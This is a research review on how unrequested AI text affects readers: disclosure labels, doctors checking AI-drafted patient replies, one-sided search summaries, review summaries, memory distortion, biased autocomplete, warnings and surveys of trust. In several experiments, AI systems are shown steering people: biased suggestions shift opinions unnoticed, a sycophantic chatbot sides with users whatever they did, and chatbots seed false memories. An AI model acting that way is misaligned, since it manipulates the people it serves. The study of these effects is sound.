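Companies often label AI text, hoping readers will take more care with it. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of label on news articles of about 250 to 300 words that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Forty people at a research campus first read four articles without labels. Half then read eight articles with a one-line label saying, for example, that an AI tool had largely generated the article. The other half read the same articles with a label of around 60 words, which also described the work of human editors and gave an address for reporting errors.

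Prajod and colleagues told all 40 participants to read the label before the article, but six later said they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. The researchers excluded these six from the analysis, along with four others because of missing gaze data. The share of people who miss the label would probably be higher at home, where nobody tells them to read it.

| Label | Mean fixation time per article | Mean number of saccades (eye jumps) |
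|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 seconds | 208 |
| One line | 58.7 seconds | 222 |
| Detailed | 49.5 seconds | 187 |

People with the one-line label looked at the page for about nine seconds longer than people with the detailed label, although they had less text to read. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short label makes readers wonder what the AI did and search the article for clues, because it lacks the explanation given in the detailed label.

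Another possible explanation is that the detailed labels, which mentioned review by human editors, reassured people enough to read the article less closely. If so, a detailed label would make readers less likely to catch a mistake. The article had no planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether the extra nine seconds people spent reading with a short label would have helped them catch one.

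The difference is also moderate (about a third of a standard deviation), and it compares two small groups of different people, so one group may just have been faster readers. Across all articles, the study does not report a clear difference between a one-line label and no label. It found a clear difference only for lifestyle articles, where fixation time rose from 47.3 to 57.8 seconds.

Most participants (22 of 34) preferred the detailed label, but six people thought readers would skip it, as they do with cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a short label that opens into a longer one. Apple's one-line label, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", appears under a text of a few words that people see many times a day, so any extra attention may wear off quickly. Labels can also change trust without improving accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that people trusted health information less when its label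 named AI as the source, even if a human professional had written it.

### Doctors who checked AI drafts

Some American health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. The drafts appear in a doctor's inbox without a request, but the patient sees nothing until the doctor presses "send". The doctor therefore has a clear point at which to check the draft, as well as the training and professional duty to do so.

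Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well this check works in a simulation, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*:

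- a misspelled medicine name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. On average, a doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. One doctor corrected all four drafts, and only five flagged the problem in the reply about the sick child.

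Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one doctor in five must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Evidently, a doctor can improve the wording without checking the medical content.

Even so, 90% of the doctors found the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. If they are right, doctors could catch a smaller share of errors in practice, where errors are probably less common than four in 18. But the patients were fictional, and doctors may take more care when a real child could be harmed. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves.

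A check that catches a third of errors is worth having, but it would reduce an error rate of 9% only to 6%. Someone glancing at a lock screen would probably do no better than these doctors, except with messages about their own family or work.

Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which gives the reviewer a reason to doubt them, whereas language models write fluent sentences even when they are wrong. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, which fits the two replies that overlooked an emergency. However, most doctors also missed the misspelled medicine, which was visible on the screen.

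Readers miss errors in requested output too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) asked people to judge plans and drafts from an AI writing assistant, some with planted errors. Their judgments were generally less accurate when there was an error, which is consistent with a tendency to accept what they are given. These experiments used different people, texts and errors, so comparing them can't show whether readers catch fewer errors in text they did not ask for.

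In real clinics, doctors seem more selective than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used. They had good reason to edit, since a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations found that drafts often missed clinical context (Patient Care Online, *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies*, 2026). But the number of edits is a poor measure of how many errors doctors catch, because many doctors in the simulation edited a faulty draft but left the error in.

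## Randomized experiments: what an unrequested summary does to beliefs and memory

An error that a reader misses does harm only if the reader believes it, remembers it or acts on it. Researchers can measure these effects by randomly assigning who sees a summary and which version. In most experiments so far, researchers deliberately made the AI text one-sided or false, so the results show how strongly a bad summary affects people, but not how often real products generate one.

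### One-sided summaries on a search page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. (These are not the Xu and colleagues who audited AI Overviews.) Everyone assigned to a topic saw the same 12 results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

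A control group of 396 people saw only the results. The others also saw a 100-word "AI Overview", either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote each overview from the 12 results, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. Participants then rated the topic on three six-point scales, such as "bad" to "good", and answered questions about their own plans and about public policy.

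People's attitudes moved toward whichever side the summary took. Compared with the control group, a benefits summary raised the average rating by 0.38 points and a harms summary lowered it by 0.40. Each shift is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A random person from the benefits group would have a more favorable attitude than a random person from the control group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. But the two summary groups, who saw opposite summaries of the same 12 results, ended up 0.77 points apart, or about half a standard deviation.

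The table gives the shifts toward the summary's side in standard deviations. An asterisk marks those that were statistically significant.

| Outcome | Benefits summary, compared with none | Harms summary, compared with none | Benefits summary, top compared with middle | Harms summary, top compared with middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | 0.25* | 0.27* | 0.10 | 0.17* |
| Own plans, such as drinking raw milk | 0.09 | 0.21* | 0.08 | 0.11 |
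| Views on policy | 0.04 | 0.23* | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Xu, Dash and colleagues conclude that summaries influenced all three outcomes, based on a joint test of the two kinds of summary. When each kind was tested separately, only the harms summaries clearly changed people's plans and policy views. The difference between the two kinds was not significant either, so the results do not establish that harms summaries persuade better than reassuring ones.

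Whether a page had a summary mattered more than where the summary appeared. A summary at the top changed attitudes more than one in the middle, a difference that came mainly from the summaries about harms, but placement had no significant effect on plans or policy views. The paper attributes the effect on attitudes to anchoring, the tendency of the first information a person sees to pull later judgments toward it. A simpler explanation is that more people read text at the top of a page, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

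The summaries contained only information already in the results, and people with and without a summary spent about the same time on the page. So the effect seems to come from what the summaries selected and emphasized, which an audit that checks whether the results support each claim would not detect.

The researchers asked people to browse the page but didn't specifically ask them to read the summary. They requested usefulness ratings only from people who said they had noticed and read it, and the analysis of those ratings appears to cover about 1,200 of the 1,608 people shown a summary. If the summary had no effect on the rest, its average effect on readers was about a third of a standard deviation.

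Benefits summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI in general. This is plausible. It is also a little worrying, because people tend to search for things they don't know much about. However, participants rated their familiarity and trust after they had seen the page, and seeing it may have changed their ratings.

Participants in this experiment couldn't open any results, so those who doubted the summary could read only the short extracts on the page. On a real results page they could open the results, though most don't do so.

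### Product reviews and the order of reading

Online shops often show a summary on the same page as the reviews it condenses. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading the reviews undoes the effect of the summary. They asked 278 Americans to judge four products that a friend had supposedly asked them to buy: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags.

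Participants saw each product in three stages. They began with the seller's title, picture and description. Then half saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. After each stage, they used five-point scales to rate how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

The researchers took Amazon's real summary of each product and made a second version with the judgments reversed, so that a camera with fast autofocus became one with slow autofocus. The positive and negative summaries therefore covered the same features in almost the same words. Each participant saw every combination of positive and negative summaries and reviews, including those where the summary contradicted the reviews.

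Wang and colleagues measured influence as the change in a rating after each new piece of text, multiplied by +1 if the text was positive and by −1 if it was negative, so a result above zero means the person moved toward the text. On average, the summary moved attitudes by 0.64 points and willingness to buy by 0.61.

These averages hide large differences. The coefficients in the paper imply the following shifts in attitude for a person whose previous rating was average:

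| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

A negative summary shown before the reviews lowered a product's rating by almost one and a half points out of five, while a positive summary in the same position raised it by less than a third of a point. This is not surprising, since negative reviews written by people also tend to have more effect than positive ones. But part of the gap may come from the scale. If the seller's description had already led someone to give a product a 4, a positive summary could add only one point, while a negative one could take away three. The statistical model accounted for people's previous ratings but not for this difference in how far a rating could rise or fall.

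Wang and colleagues interpret the effect of order as anchoring, but anchoring should also have made the reviews less influential when they came second. The reviews moved people about equally in either position, and moved them most when they contradicted the summary. The results better fit a narrower interpretation, in which a summary has a lot of influence on readers who have nothing else to go on and much less on those who have read the reviews. This may be rational, because people can still learn a lot from the reviews after reading the summary, but little from the summary after reading the four reviews it claims to condense.

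People who read the originals after a misleading summary largely corrected their opinion of the product, which is somewhat encouraging for oversight. But the experiment showed them the originals, while shoppers at home can stop after the summary. Amazon and Google both place their summaries where people will usually see them first.

### What people thought had influenced them

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. The reviews had the best average rank, at 1.33, followed by the description at 2.31 and the summary at 2.36. One participant wrote that they listen to people over AI.

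People's rankings did not always match how their ratings changed. In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews above the summary although the summary had changed their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues call the first mistake unrecognized reliance and argue that making people more skeptical of AI would not help, because these people were already skeptical.

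Their conclusion may be right, but the method exaggerates the gap. Suppose a negative summary lowers a shopper's rating from 4 to 2, and four negative reviews then confirm it. The reviews don't change the rating, so by this measure the summary had all the influence. The shopper could still truthfully say that the reviews were more helpful, because they would not have trusted their own opinion without the reviews. In about a quarter of all cases, the summary came first and the reviews agreed with it, so this situation could account for many of the mismatches.

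The purchases were also imaginary, and the edited summaries were more extreme than Amazon's usual ones. A shop loses sales if a summary dwells on complaints, so it has a reason to soften those complaints. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes another study, in which people were far more likely to say they were interested in buying a product after reading an AI summary than after reading a human reviewer's text. If real summaries make products sound better than the reviews do, the typical harm would be an unnecessary purchase rather than a sale lost to a harsh summary.

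### Memory of a car crash

Unlike shoppers, who form an opinion of something they have never seen, people who receive a recap of a meeting or a thread were there or have read it. They may still miss a mistake in the recap, because false information received after an event can change how people remember it. In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues published experiments in which people saw slides of a car accident and later received false information about a road sign. Many then misremembered the sign, a result now known as the misinformation effect.

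Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, updated this research in two steps. They first examined what mistakes AI systems make when summarizing a simple event. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), they used two 25-second animated clips, identical except that a red car approached a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. In both, the car turned and hit a pedestrian. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and write at least 300 words.

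Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors. They omitted about half of the central details on average, and 60% of them added things that were not in the clip, such as extra pedestrians. The collision was missing from 19 of the 20. One summary stated that the pedestrian had not entered the road.

These results are startling for such an easy task, but they are not an error rate for AI summaries in general. They come from only two clips, one prompt and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, low-cost models. Summarizing a video is also a different task from shortening a text message.

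In the second step, Sim and colleagues showed one of the clips to 331 people, of whom 328 passed the attention checks. Between 24 and 48 hours later, the participants read a summary of the event and then took a memory test of 12 two-choice questions. Some read a summary with the correct sign. The others read AI text in which the researchers had changed a stop sign to a yield sign, or the reverse.

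Of the people who read the correct version, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one, which is slightly worse than guessing. They still remembered the clip in general, since 96.6% of answers about whether it was day or night were correct.

The 39-point gap combines two effects, because an accurate summary helps people as well as a misleading one hurting them. A simple model separates them. Suppose that a share of people, *t*, answer whatever the summary told them, and that the rest answer from memory and are right with probability *m*. Then:

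- with an accurate summary, *t* + (1 − *t*)*m* = 0.836;
- with a misleading summary, (1 − *t*)*m* = 0.448.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *t* = 0.388, so *m* is about 0.73. On this model, roughly four people in ten followed the summary, and about 73% would have been right without one. The misleading version therefore lowered accuracy by 28 points, and the accurate one raised it by 11. Real people are not so neatly divided, but the calculation shows why the 39-point gap between the two versions overstates the damage done by the misleading one.

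It is also unclear whether the summary changed anyone's memory. Some of those four in ten may have remembered a stop sign until the summary replaced it with a yield sign. Others may never have noticed the sign and reasonably relied on the summary. A two-choice test can't distinguish these groups. The distinction matters less for oversight than for psychology, because neither group caught the error.

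Sim and colleagues probably made the effect larger by giving people the summary a day or two after the clip and testing them immediately afterwards. SmarterArticles notes that in the 1978 experiments, false information had more effect when people received it just before the test than right after the event. A recap that arrives within minutes of a meeting may therefore distort memory less.

SmarterArticles overstates the findings slightly when it argues that the first half of the study shows errors of exactly this kind to be routine. The most striking error in the AI summaries was leaving out the collision, whereas the memory test swapped one sign for another. Someone who has watched a car hit a pedestrian is unlikely to forget it because a summary fails to mention it. Changed details, such as a date or the name of the person who agreed to do a task, are a more realistic danger because people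 remember them less firmly.

### Suggestions that finish the sentence

Autocomplete tools, such as Gmail's Smart Compose, differ from a summary because the AI text becomes part of what the person writes. In an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people whose writing assistant was biased toward one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that answer as people who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

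*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments, on 2,582 people in total. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants wrote about one of these issues while the assistant offered suggestions favoring one side, then answered a survey about their own views.

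Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that participants' views moved toward the assistant's side by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the scale's width. The mock search summaries moved people by about a thirteenth of their scale, but the comparison is loose because the topics and questions were different. In a more direct comparison within the autocomplete research, biased suggestions changed opinions more than giving people ready-made arguments to read.

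Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' explanation that people in effect write the biased views themselves, and that putting a view into one's own words can change what one thinks. This explanation can't be complete, because Particle.news reports that people's views shifted even if they did not accept the suggested text. Reading the suggestions, or spending several minutes rejecting them, seems to have had some effect too.

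Most participants did not realize that the suggestions were biased or that their own opinions had changed. This makes autocomplete harder to oversee than a summary. A wrong summary stays on the screen as separate text, so somebody can compare it with its source. A suggestion disappears if the writer ignores it and becomes part of their text if they accept it. Most suggestions on a question like the death penalty are also not false.

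### Whether warnings help

Companies often answer criticism of unprompted output with a label or a warning, as Apple did with its news summaries. The results of these experiments mostly suggest that such notices do little to help. In the autocomplete study, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither approach prevented the shift in participants' views.

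In the memory study, labeling the summary as AI-written did not help either. The researchers told some people that an AI system had written the summary and others that a human had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that both groups accepted the false detail equally often, regardless of their trust in AI or familiarity with it. But the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the label. If half of the 328 participants read the misleading version, and half of those were told that AI had written it, each group had only about 80 people. With groups of that size, a true difference of ten percentage points would usually go undetected.

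*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a chat experiment that points the same way. The chatbot took the user's side in a personal conflict whatever the user had done. People can evidently think less of an AI system because of a warning label and still let it influence them.

But some warnings work. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people made medical decisions with AI recommendations. In one, they gave everyone the same error rate, but expressed it to some as the system's accuracy (for example, "right 80% of the time") and to others as its risk of error ("wrong 20% of the time"). Stressing the risk of error made people less likely to follow incorrect recommendations and less likely to pick up the system's bias themselves.

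The results probably differ partly because the medical decisions had right answers. A person who took the warning seriously could examine the case again and notice that the recommendation did not fit. Someone warned about bias in an essay on the death penalty has no such test, and someone who has forgotten a road sign can't look at it again. If so, a warning helps readers who have something to check the text against. The warning in the medical study also gave a number, which Apple and Google don't provide.

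### The missing comparison

These experiments leave little doubt that unrequested AI text can change people's opinions and their answers to memory questions. They are much weaker evidence about what happens on ordinary phones and search pages. In the shopping and memory studies, the summary was a required step, whereas people at home may scroll past it. Most measurements were also taken within minutes, and a shift in attitude that is gone by the next morning matters far less than one that lasts. However, seeing similar summaries every week may renew the effect before it fades.

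The larger gap is that almost none of the studies gave people the same text with and without a request. They compared a summary with no summary, or a false summary with a true one. Those comparisons are enough to show that unrequested output has an effect, but not that it has a larger effect than requested output.

In research at the MIT Media Lab, chatbots that slipped false details into a conversation caused significantly more false memories than ordinary misleading text did. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that these conversations also reduced people's memory of correct information. A conversation gives an error more chances to come up, and people may think harder about what is said in it.

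Experts who deliberately use an AI system can also overlook its influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyze data with an AI coding agent. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Because both options were reasonable, these results don't show a failure to catch errors.

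Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked difficult questions that participants could decline to answer, chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Some participants could request the advice, while others saw it on the screen without asking for it.

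People with access to AI advice almost never declined to answer, whether or not they had requested the advice. They answered correctly about one-third as often as people without AI, but were nearly twice as confident. Paying for correct answers and penalizing wrong ones made people seek and follow the advice less, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

This suggests that asking for an answer does not by itself make people more careful with it. The result may not apply to notification summaries, however. A lock screen summary arrives while its reader is thinking about something else, but everyone in the experiment was already working on the question when the advice appeared, so even the displayed advice resembled a reply.

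A better test is hard to design because researchers can't assign people to want a summary, and a person who presses a button because the instructions say so has not really made a request. Comparing people who asked with people who didn't would mix the effect of asking with the effect of caring about the subject.

One solution is to record people's interests first and randomize the delivery afterwards. The experiment could run for a month on participants' own phones, with news alerts and group messages that the researchers supply:

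1. A week before the start, participants mark the subjects they would ask an assistant about.
2. For each subject, the software randomly assigns participants to one of three groups. One group sees a summary on the lock screen without asking. Another gets exactly the same text, but only after asking about the subject. The last group sees only the original messages.
3. About one summary in 20 contains a planted error, such as a wrong date, a reversed claim or a missing condition. The original is always one tap away.
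4. The software records whether people open the original, ask a follow-up question or report a mistake. A short quiz tests what they believe the same evening and again a week later, after which the researchers correct every error.

The errors need to be rare, because people who see one every few minutes start to look for them. The researchers would also have to supply harmless material, since a false date planted in someone's real messages could make them miss an appointment.

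Some people in the request group would never ask for a summary, so they would never see the error. The researchers should therefore report both how many people in each group ended up with a false belief and what share of those who read the faulty text noticed the mistake (the detection rate). The first result depends partly on how many people see each summary. Unrequested summaries could leave more people with false beliefs even if readers notice the errors at least as often. In that case, the problem would be that more people see the summaries, not how people read them.

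The experiment would be affordable. If 30% of people who asked for a summary noticed an error in it, compared with 20% of those who had not asked, the researchers would need about 300 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to recruit more, because many participants would not read the summary that contained the error.

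## Surveys and interviews: what people say they see, trust and want

Experiments can detect influence that readers don't notice, but they rarely show whether readers wanted the summaries, so researchers have to ask them.

### Who sees AI summaries

Pew Research Center asked American adults in August 2025 and again in August 2026 how often they come across AI summaries in search results. The first survey had 5,153 respondents. The second had 5,166, according to *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026).

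| How often people say they see AI summaries | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely often | 23% | 32% |
| Often | 22% | 27% |
| Sometimes | 20% | 18% |
| Rarely | 9% | 6% |
| Never, or do not use search engines | 13% | 8% |
| Not sure | 13% | 9% |

The share of Americans who say they see AI summaries in search results at least often rose from 45% to 59%. Eddy (2026) points out in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that the summaries may have become more common, people may have become better at noticing them, or both. Browsing records support the first explanation but don't rule out the second. The share of Google searches with an AI overview apparently more than doubled between March 2025 and early 2026.

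In 2025, 62% of adults under 30 said they saw AI summaries in search results at least often, compared with 23% of those 65 and older, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. The gap may exist because older people search less, type fewer questions, or read the summaries without realizing what they are. Only the last is a problem for oversight, and the survey can't show how common it is.

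In February 2026, Pew instead asked 5,119 adults whether they ever read the AI summaries above search results. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% were not sure. Having read a single summary is enough for a "yes", so these answers can't be combined with the August figures to show a trend.

In the same survey, 49% said they use chatbots. Even if every chatbot user also reads search summaries, at least 11% of adults (60 − 49) read the summaries without using a chatbot. Most people who don't use chatbots said one reason was that the answers might be inaccurate. Some of them have therefore avoided asking AI for answers partly because they doubt its accuracy, but still get AI output they did not ask for.

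A low opinion of AI doesn't seem to keep people from reading AI search summaries. Adults under 30 were more likely than those 50 and older to expect AI to harm society (48% compared with 37%). Yet 72% of adults under 30 read the summaries, compared with 38% of people 65 and older, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026).

### Usefulness and trust

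In August 2025, 20% of people who had seen AI summaries in search results found them extremely or very useful, 52% somewhat useful, and 28% not too or not at all useful. About half (53%) had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot.

In August 2026, the share who found the summaries extremely or very useful had risen to 25%, and the share with at least some trust in them had risen to 58%. These figures come from Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter written with AI and checked by a human editor. A newsletter of this kind is a weak source, but its figures for how often people see the summaries match Pew's.

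Both increases are about five percentage points, which is more than chance would usually produce with roughly 4,000 people answering each year. The share of all adults who trust the summaries rose by more, because more adults have now seen them. If everyone who answered "rarely" or more often is counted as having seen them, that group was 74% of adults in 2025 and 83% in 2026. On that assumption, the share of all adults with at least some trust rose from about 39% (0.53 × 0.74) to about 48% (0.58 × 0.83).

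This increase may be reasonable. Oumi's tests found that overviews gave the right answer more often in February 2026 than in October 2025, though their links supported the answers less well. People may also have got used to the summaries. It is sensible to have "some trust" in a source that is usually right, but that doesn't help a reader decide which summaries to doubt.

Trust in search summaries also matters when people doubt something they read elsewhere. Reed reports that seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true. A person who doubts a headline on their lock screen may look it up and find another AI summary at the top of the page. The second summary is a useful check if it draws on sound reporting, but in the rabies case, anyone who looked up the hoax on DuckDuckGo could have found an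 answer that confirmed it.

### Trust among people who chose to use a chatbot

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, by Egan, Robertson and colleagues, is a yearly survey of news audiences in many countries. It found that about a fifth of people trust answers from AI chatbots, while 37% trust the news in general, according to Press Gazette's *news publishing trends for 2026*. In the United Kingdom, only 6% trust chatbot answers. Among people who actively use chatbots for news, 44% trust the answers, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

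The gap between the fifth and the 44% could arise because people who distrust chatbots mostly avoid them. Search summaries also reach people who distrust them. In Pew's 2025 survey, 46% of people who had seen the summaries had little or no trust in them, and Google has no setting to turn them off. The audience for unprompted output therefore includes many more reluctant readers, who might check it more carefully or simply scroll past.

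There is less survey evidence about alerts and news summaries. The Fix's *What we learned from Digital News Report 2025* (2025) cites the previous year's report, in which 21% of respondents regularly got to news through mobile alerts and 27% were interested in AI summaries. The Fix warns that people find it hard to be enthusiastic about a feature they have never used, and the same caution applies to their objections. Still, if only about a quarter of people say they want a feature, a company that turns it on for everyone can't assume that most of them would have asked for it.

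### Help after every move

Unlike surveys this broad, small studies can show why someone dislikes unrequested help, because researchers watch people use a system and then talk to them.

*Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI helper called PEARL in a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming, or getting several processes to run at once without blocking each other. Players link signals on a board to control moving arrows. By default, PEARL offered advice every time a player made a new link, with no minimum gap between messages. Players could turn off this unprompted advice in a sidebar, and could also ask PEARL questions.

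Ten people with computer science degrees played one level of a game with PEARL and another with charts showing how other players had solved it. Each session lasted 20 minutes. Most participants preferred the charts, and at least five minimized or abandoned PEARL while playing. The researchers attribute this to PEARL's unrequested messages, its generic answers and participants' lack of trust in it. Four participants found that PEARL's explanations complemented the charts in certain situations, when they had started the exchange themselves.

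This contrast suggests that the same helper can be welcome or annoying depending on who starts the conversation. But players who ask a question are probably stuck and have more use for an answer, and they may have liked PEARL more to begin with, which could also explain the contrast. An experiment could separate these effects by giving stuck players the same advice, sometimes on request and sometimes unprompted.

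*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better reception for a system that interrupts people in daily life. The system runs on smart glasses and a phone, and uses video, sound, movement and location to guess what the wearer needs, such as the time of the next bus when they approach a stop. Of 20 people in a user study, 85% were satisfied and willing to use it every day.

That is 17 people, and with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%. Being willing to use something every day also doesn't mean still wearing it months later. The result may be partly due to design, since ProAgent limits when it delivers help and adapts to the user's feedback, whereas PEARL had no limit on how often it could speak. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

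### A mother's day, summarized for her son

When a summary is about a person, it is harder to separate whether it is wrong from whether it is unwelcome. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI summaries of an older person's day, written for relatives who live elsewhere. The system wrote a few paragraphs based on data from a phone, a watch and sensors in the home. After interviewing 12 relatives and two older adults, the researchers sent one woman's son daily summaries about her for three months, and reviewed them with both mother and son.

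Engagement with the summaries was 95.6% for the mother and 90.0% for the son, which a company would probably consider a great success. The regular conversations revealed problems that were not visible in these figures. A summary might say the mother had "remained mostly sedentary" and then list her movements around the kitchen. Each sentence matched the sensor data, but she felt that together they made her look inactive and housebound. She wanted the summary to mention things like walking her dog.

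She knew how her day had gone, so the summary could not mislead her and she could easily have corrected it. She worried about what her son would think, because he read it to learn about her day and, not having been there, could not easily check it. Many message summaries have the same problem. A friend who wrote "I might be late" would notice that a phone had shortened it to "will be late", but the friend never sees the summary.

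Before the study, the mother said she was willing to share anything in the summaries. She began to worry only once her son was receiving the summaries. The researchers had expected something like this, since they found it hard to learn from interviews alone what would feel like an invasion of privacy.

One participant came to accept the inaccuracies. In a satisfaction survey, this acceptance would look the same as an improvement in the summary's accuracy. A single pair can't show how common these reactions are, but it shows that regular use, consent and discomfort can exist together.

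### Three complaints that surveys mix together

Survey respondents who call AI summaries "not too useful" could mean that the text is wrong, that it gets in the way, or that they never agreed to have it. A company that assumes they are complaining about accuracy may put its effort into improving the model when they wanted to switch the summaries off.

| Complaint | Example | What would help | What would remain |
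|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong | "Netanyahu arrested" | Better models, checks before display, a higher display threshold | Accurate text can still arrive at a bad moment |
| It interrupts | PEARL's advice after every new link | Fewer messages, better timing, help on request | A false line in a quiet daily digest is still false |
| Nobody agreed to it | A search overview with no off switch | Asking first, and letting people turn off that feature alone | People can agree to a feature that makes mistakes |

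Some remedies for one complaint make another worse. An assistant that asks permission before each suggestion interrupts twice. A phone that holds its alerts until evening interrupts less, but it can deliver a message about an early daycare pickup too late. Raising the threshold for showing suggestions reduces both errors and interruptions, but it also hides some help that people would have wanted.

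People other than the reader can also complain about consent. The BBC had not agreed to let phones rewrite its headlines, and an iPhone owner who turned the summaries on could not agree on its behalf. The mother in the sensor study was similarly the subject of a text meant for somebody else, so an off switch for the reader would not help her or the BBC.

Pollsters could separate the complaints with three questions. Has a summary given you information you later found to be wrong? Has one distracted you from what you were doing? Would you turn summaries off if you could? The first question is much harder to answer than the other two. Answers to those would be fairly reliable, since people usually know when something annoys them and know best what they want.

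### What people cannot report

Like published cases, surveys count only the errors that people notice. Suppose two people each read ten wrong summaries in a year. One checks often and finds five of the errors, while the other checks nothing and finds none. The person who checks will probably report more errors and less trust.

The same problem affects surveys about chatbots. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots think they see inaccurate information at least sometimes. This could reflect bad answers or alert readers, and it could include correct answers that contradicted what readers already believed. Plainspoke adds that only 29% of these users find it easy to tell what is true, while 36% find it difficult and 34% are not sure.

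People also overstate how much they check. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes the *Digital News Report 2026* as finding that 42% of chatbot users always or often click through to the original news sources. The Decoder gives 4% for what seems to be the same habit. The two figures agree if the 4% is a share of the whole public, since about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week and 42% of 10% is 4.2%.

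Even so, 42% is hard to reconcile with browsing records, in which only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside website. The size of the gap suggests that some people report the checking they think they should do, rather than what they actually do. News questions may also lead to more clicks than requests for recipes or cover letters, and respondents can interpret "often" differently.

Finally, people may not know that they have read AI text. When Pew asked what kind of AI first comes to mind, 29% named chatbots and only 3% named search engines. The 10% who weren't sure whether they read AI summaries recognized their uncertainty, but someone who takes an overview for an ordinary part of Google would answer "no" without realizing it was wrong. In the field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, satisfaction stayed the same when overviews disappeared, and in the shopping study many people underestimated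 how much a summary had influenced them.

Researchers could measure part of this gap by surveying people whose browsing they already record, as Pew did with its panel in March 2025. If someone answers that they never see AI summaries but their history contains 40 pages with one, they either ignored all 40 or read some without recognizing them. Showing that person one of the pages and asking who wrote the text at the top would help determine which happened.

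## Decision theory: how reliable unprompted output should be

Decision theory, the study of choices under uncertainty, gives a way to calculate a system's display threshold from the benefits of being right and the harms of being wrong. Nobody has measured these benefits and harms for most products, so the calculation is more useful for comparing situations than for producing an exact figure.

### Act, ask or stay silent

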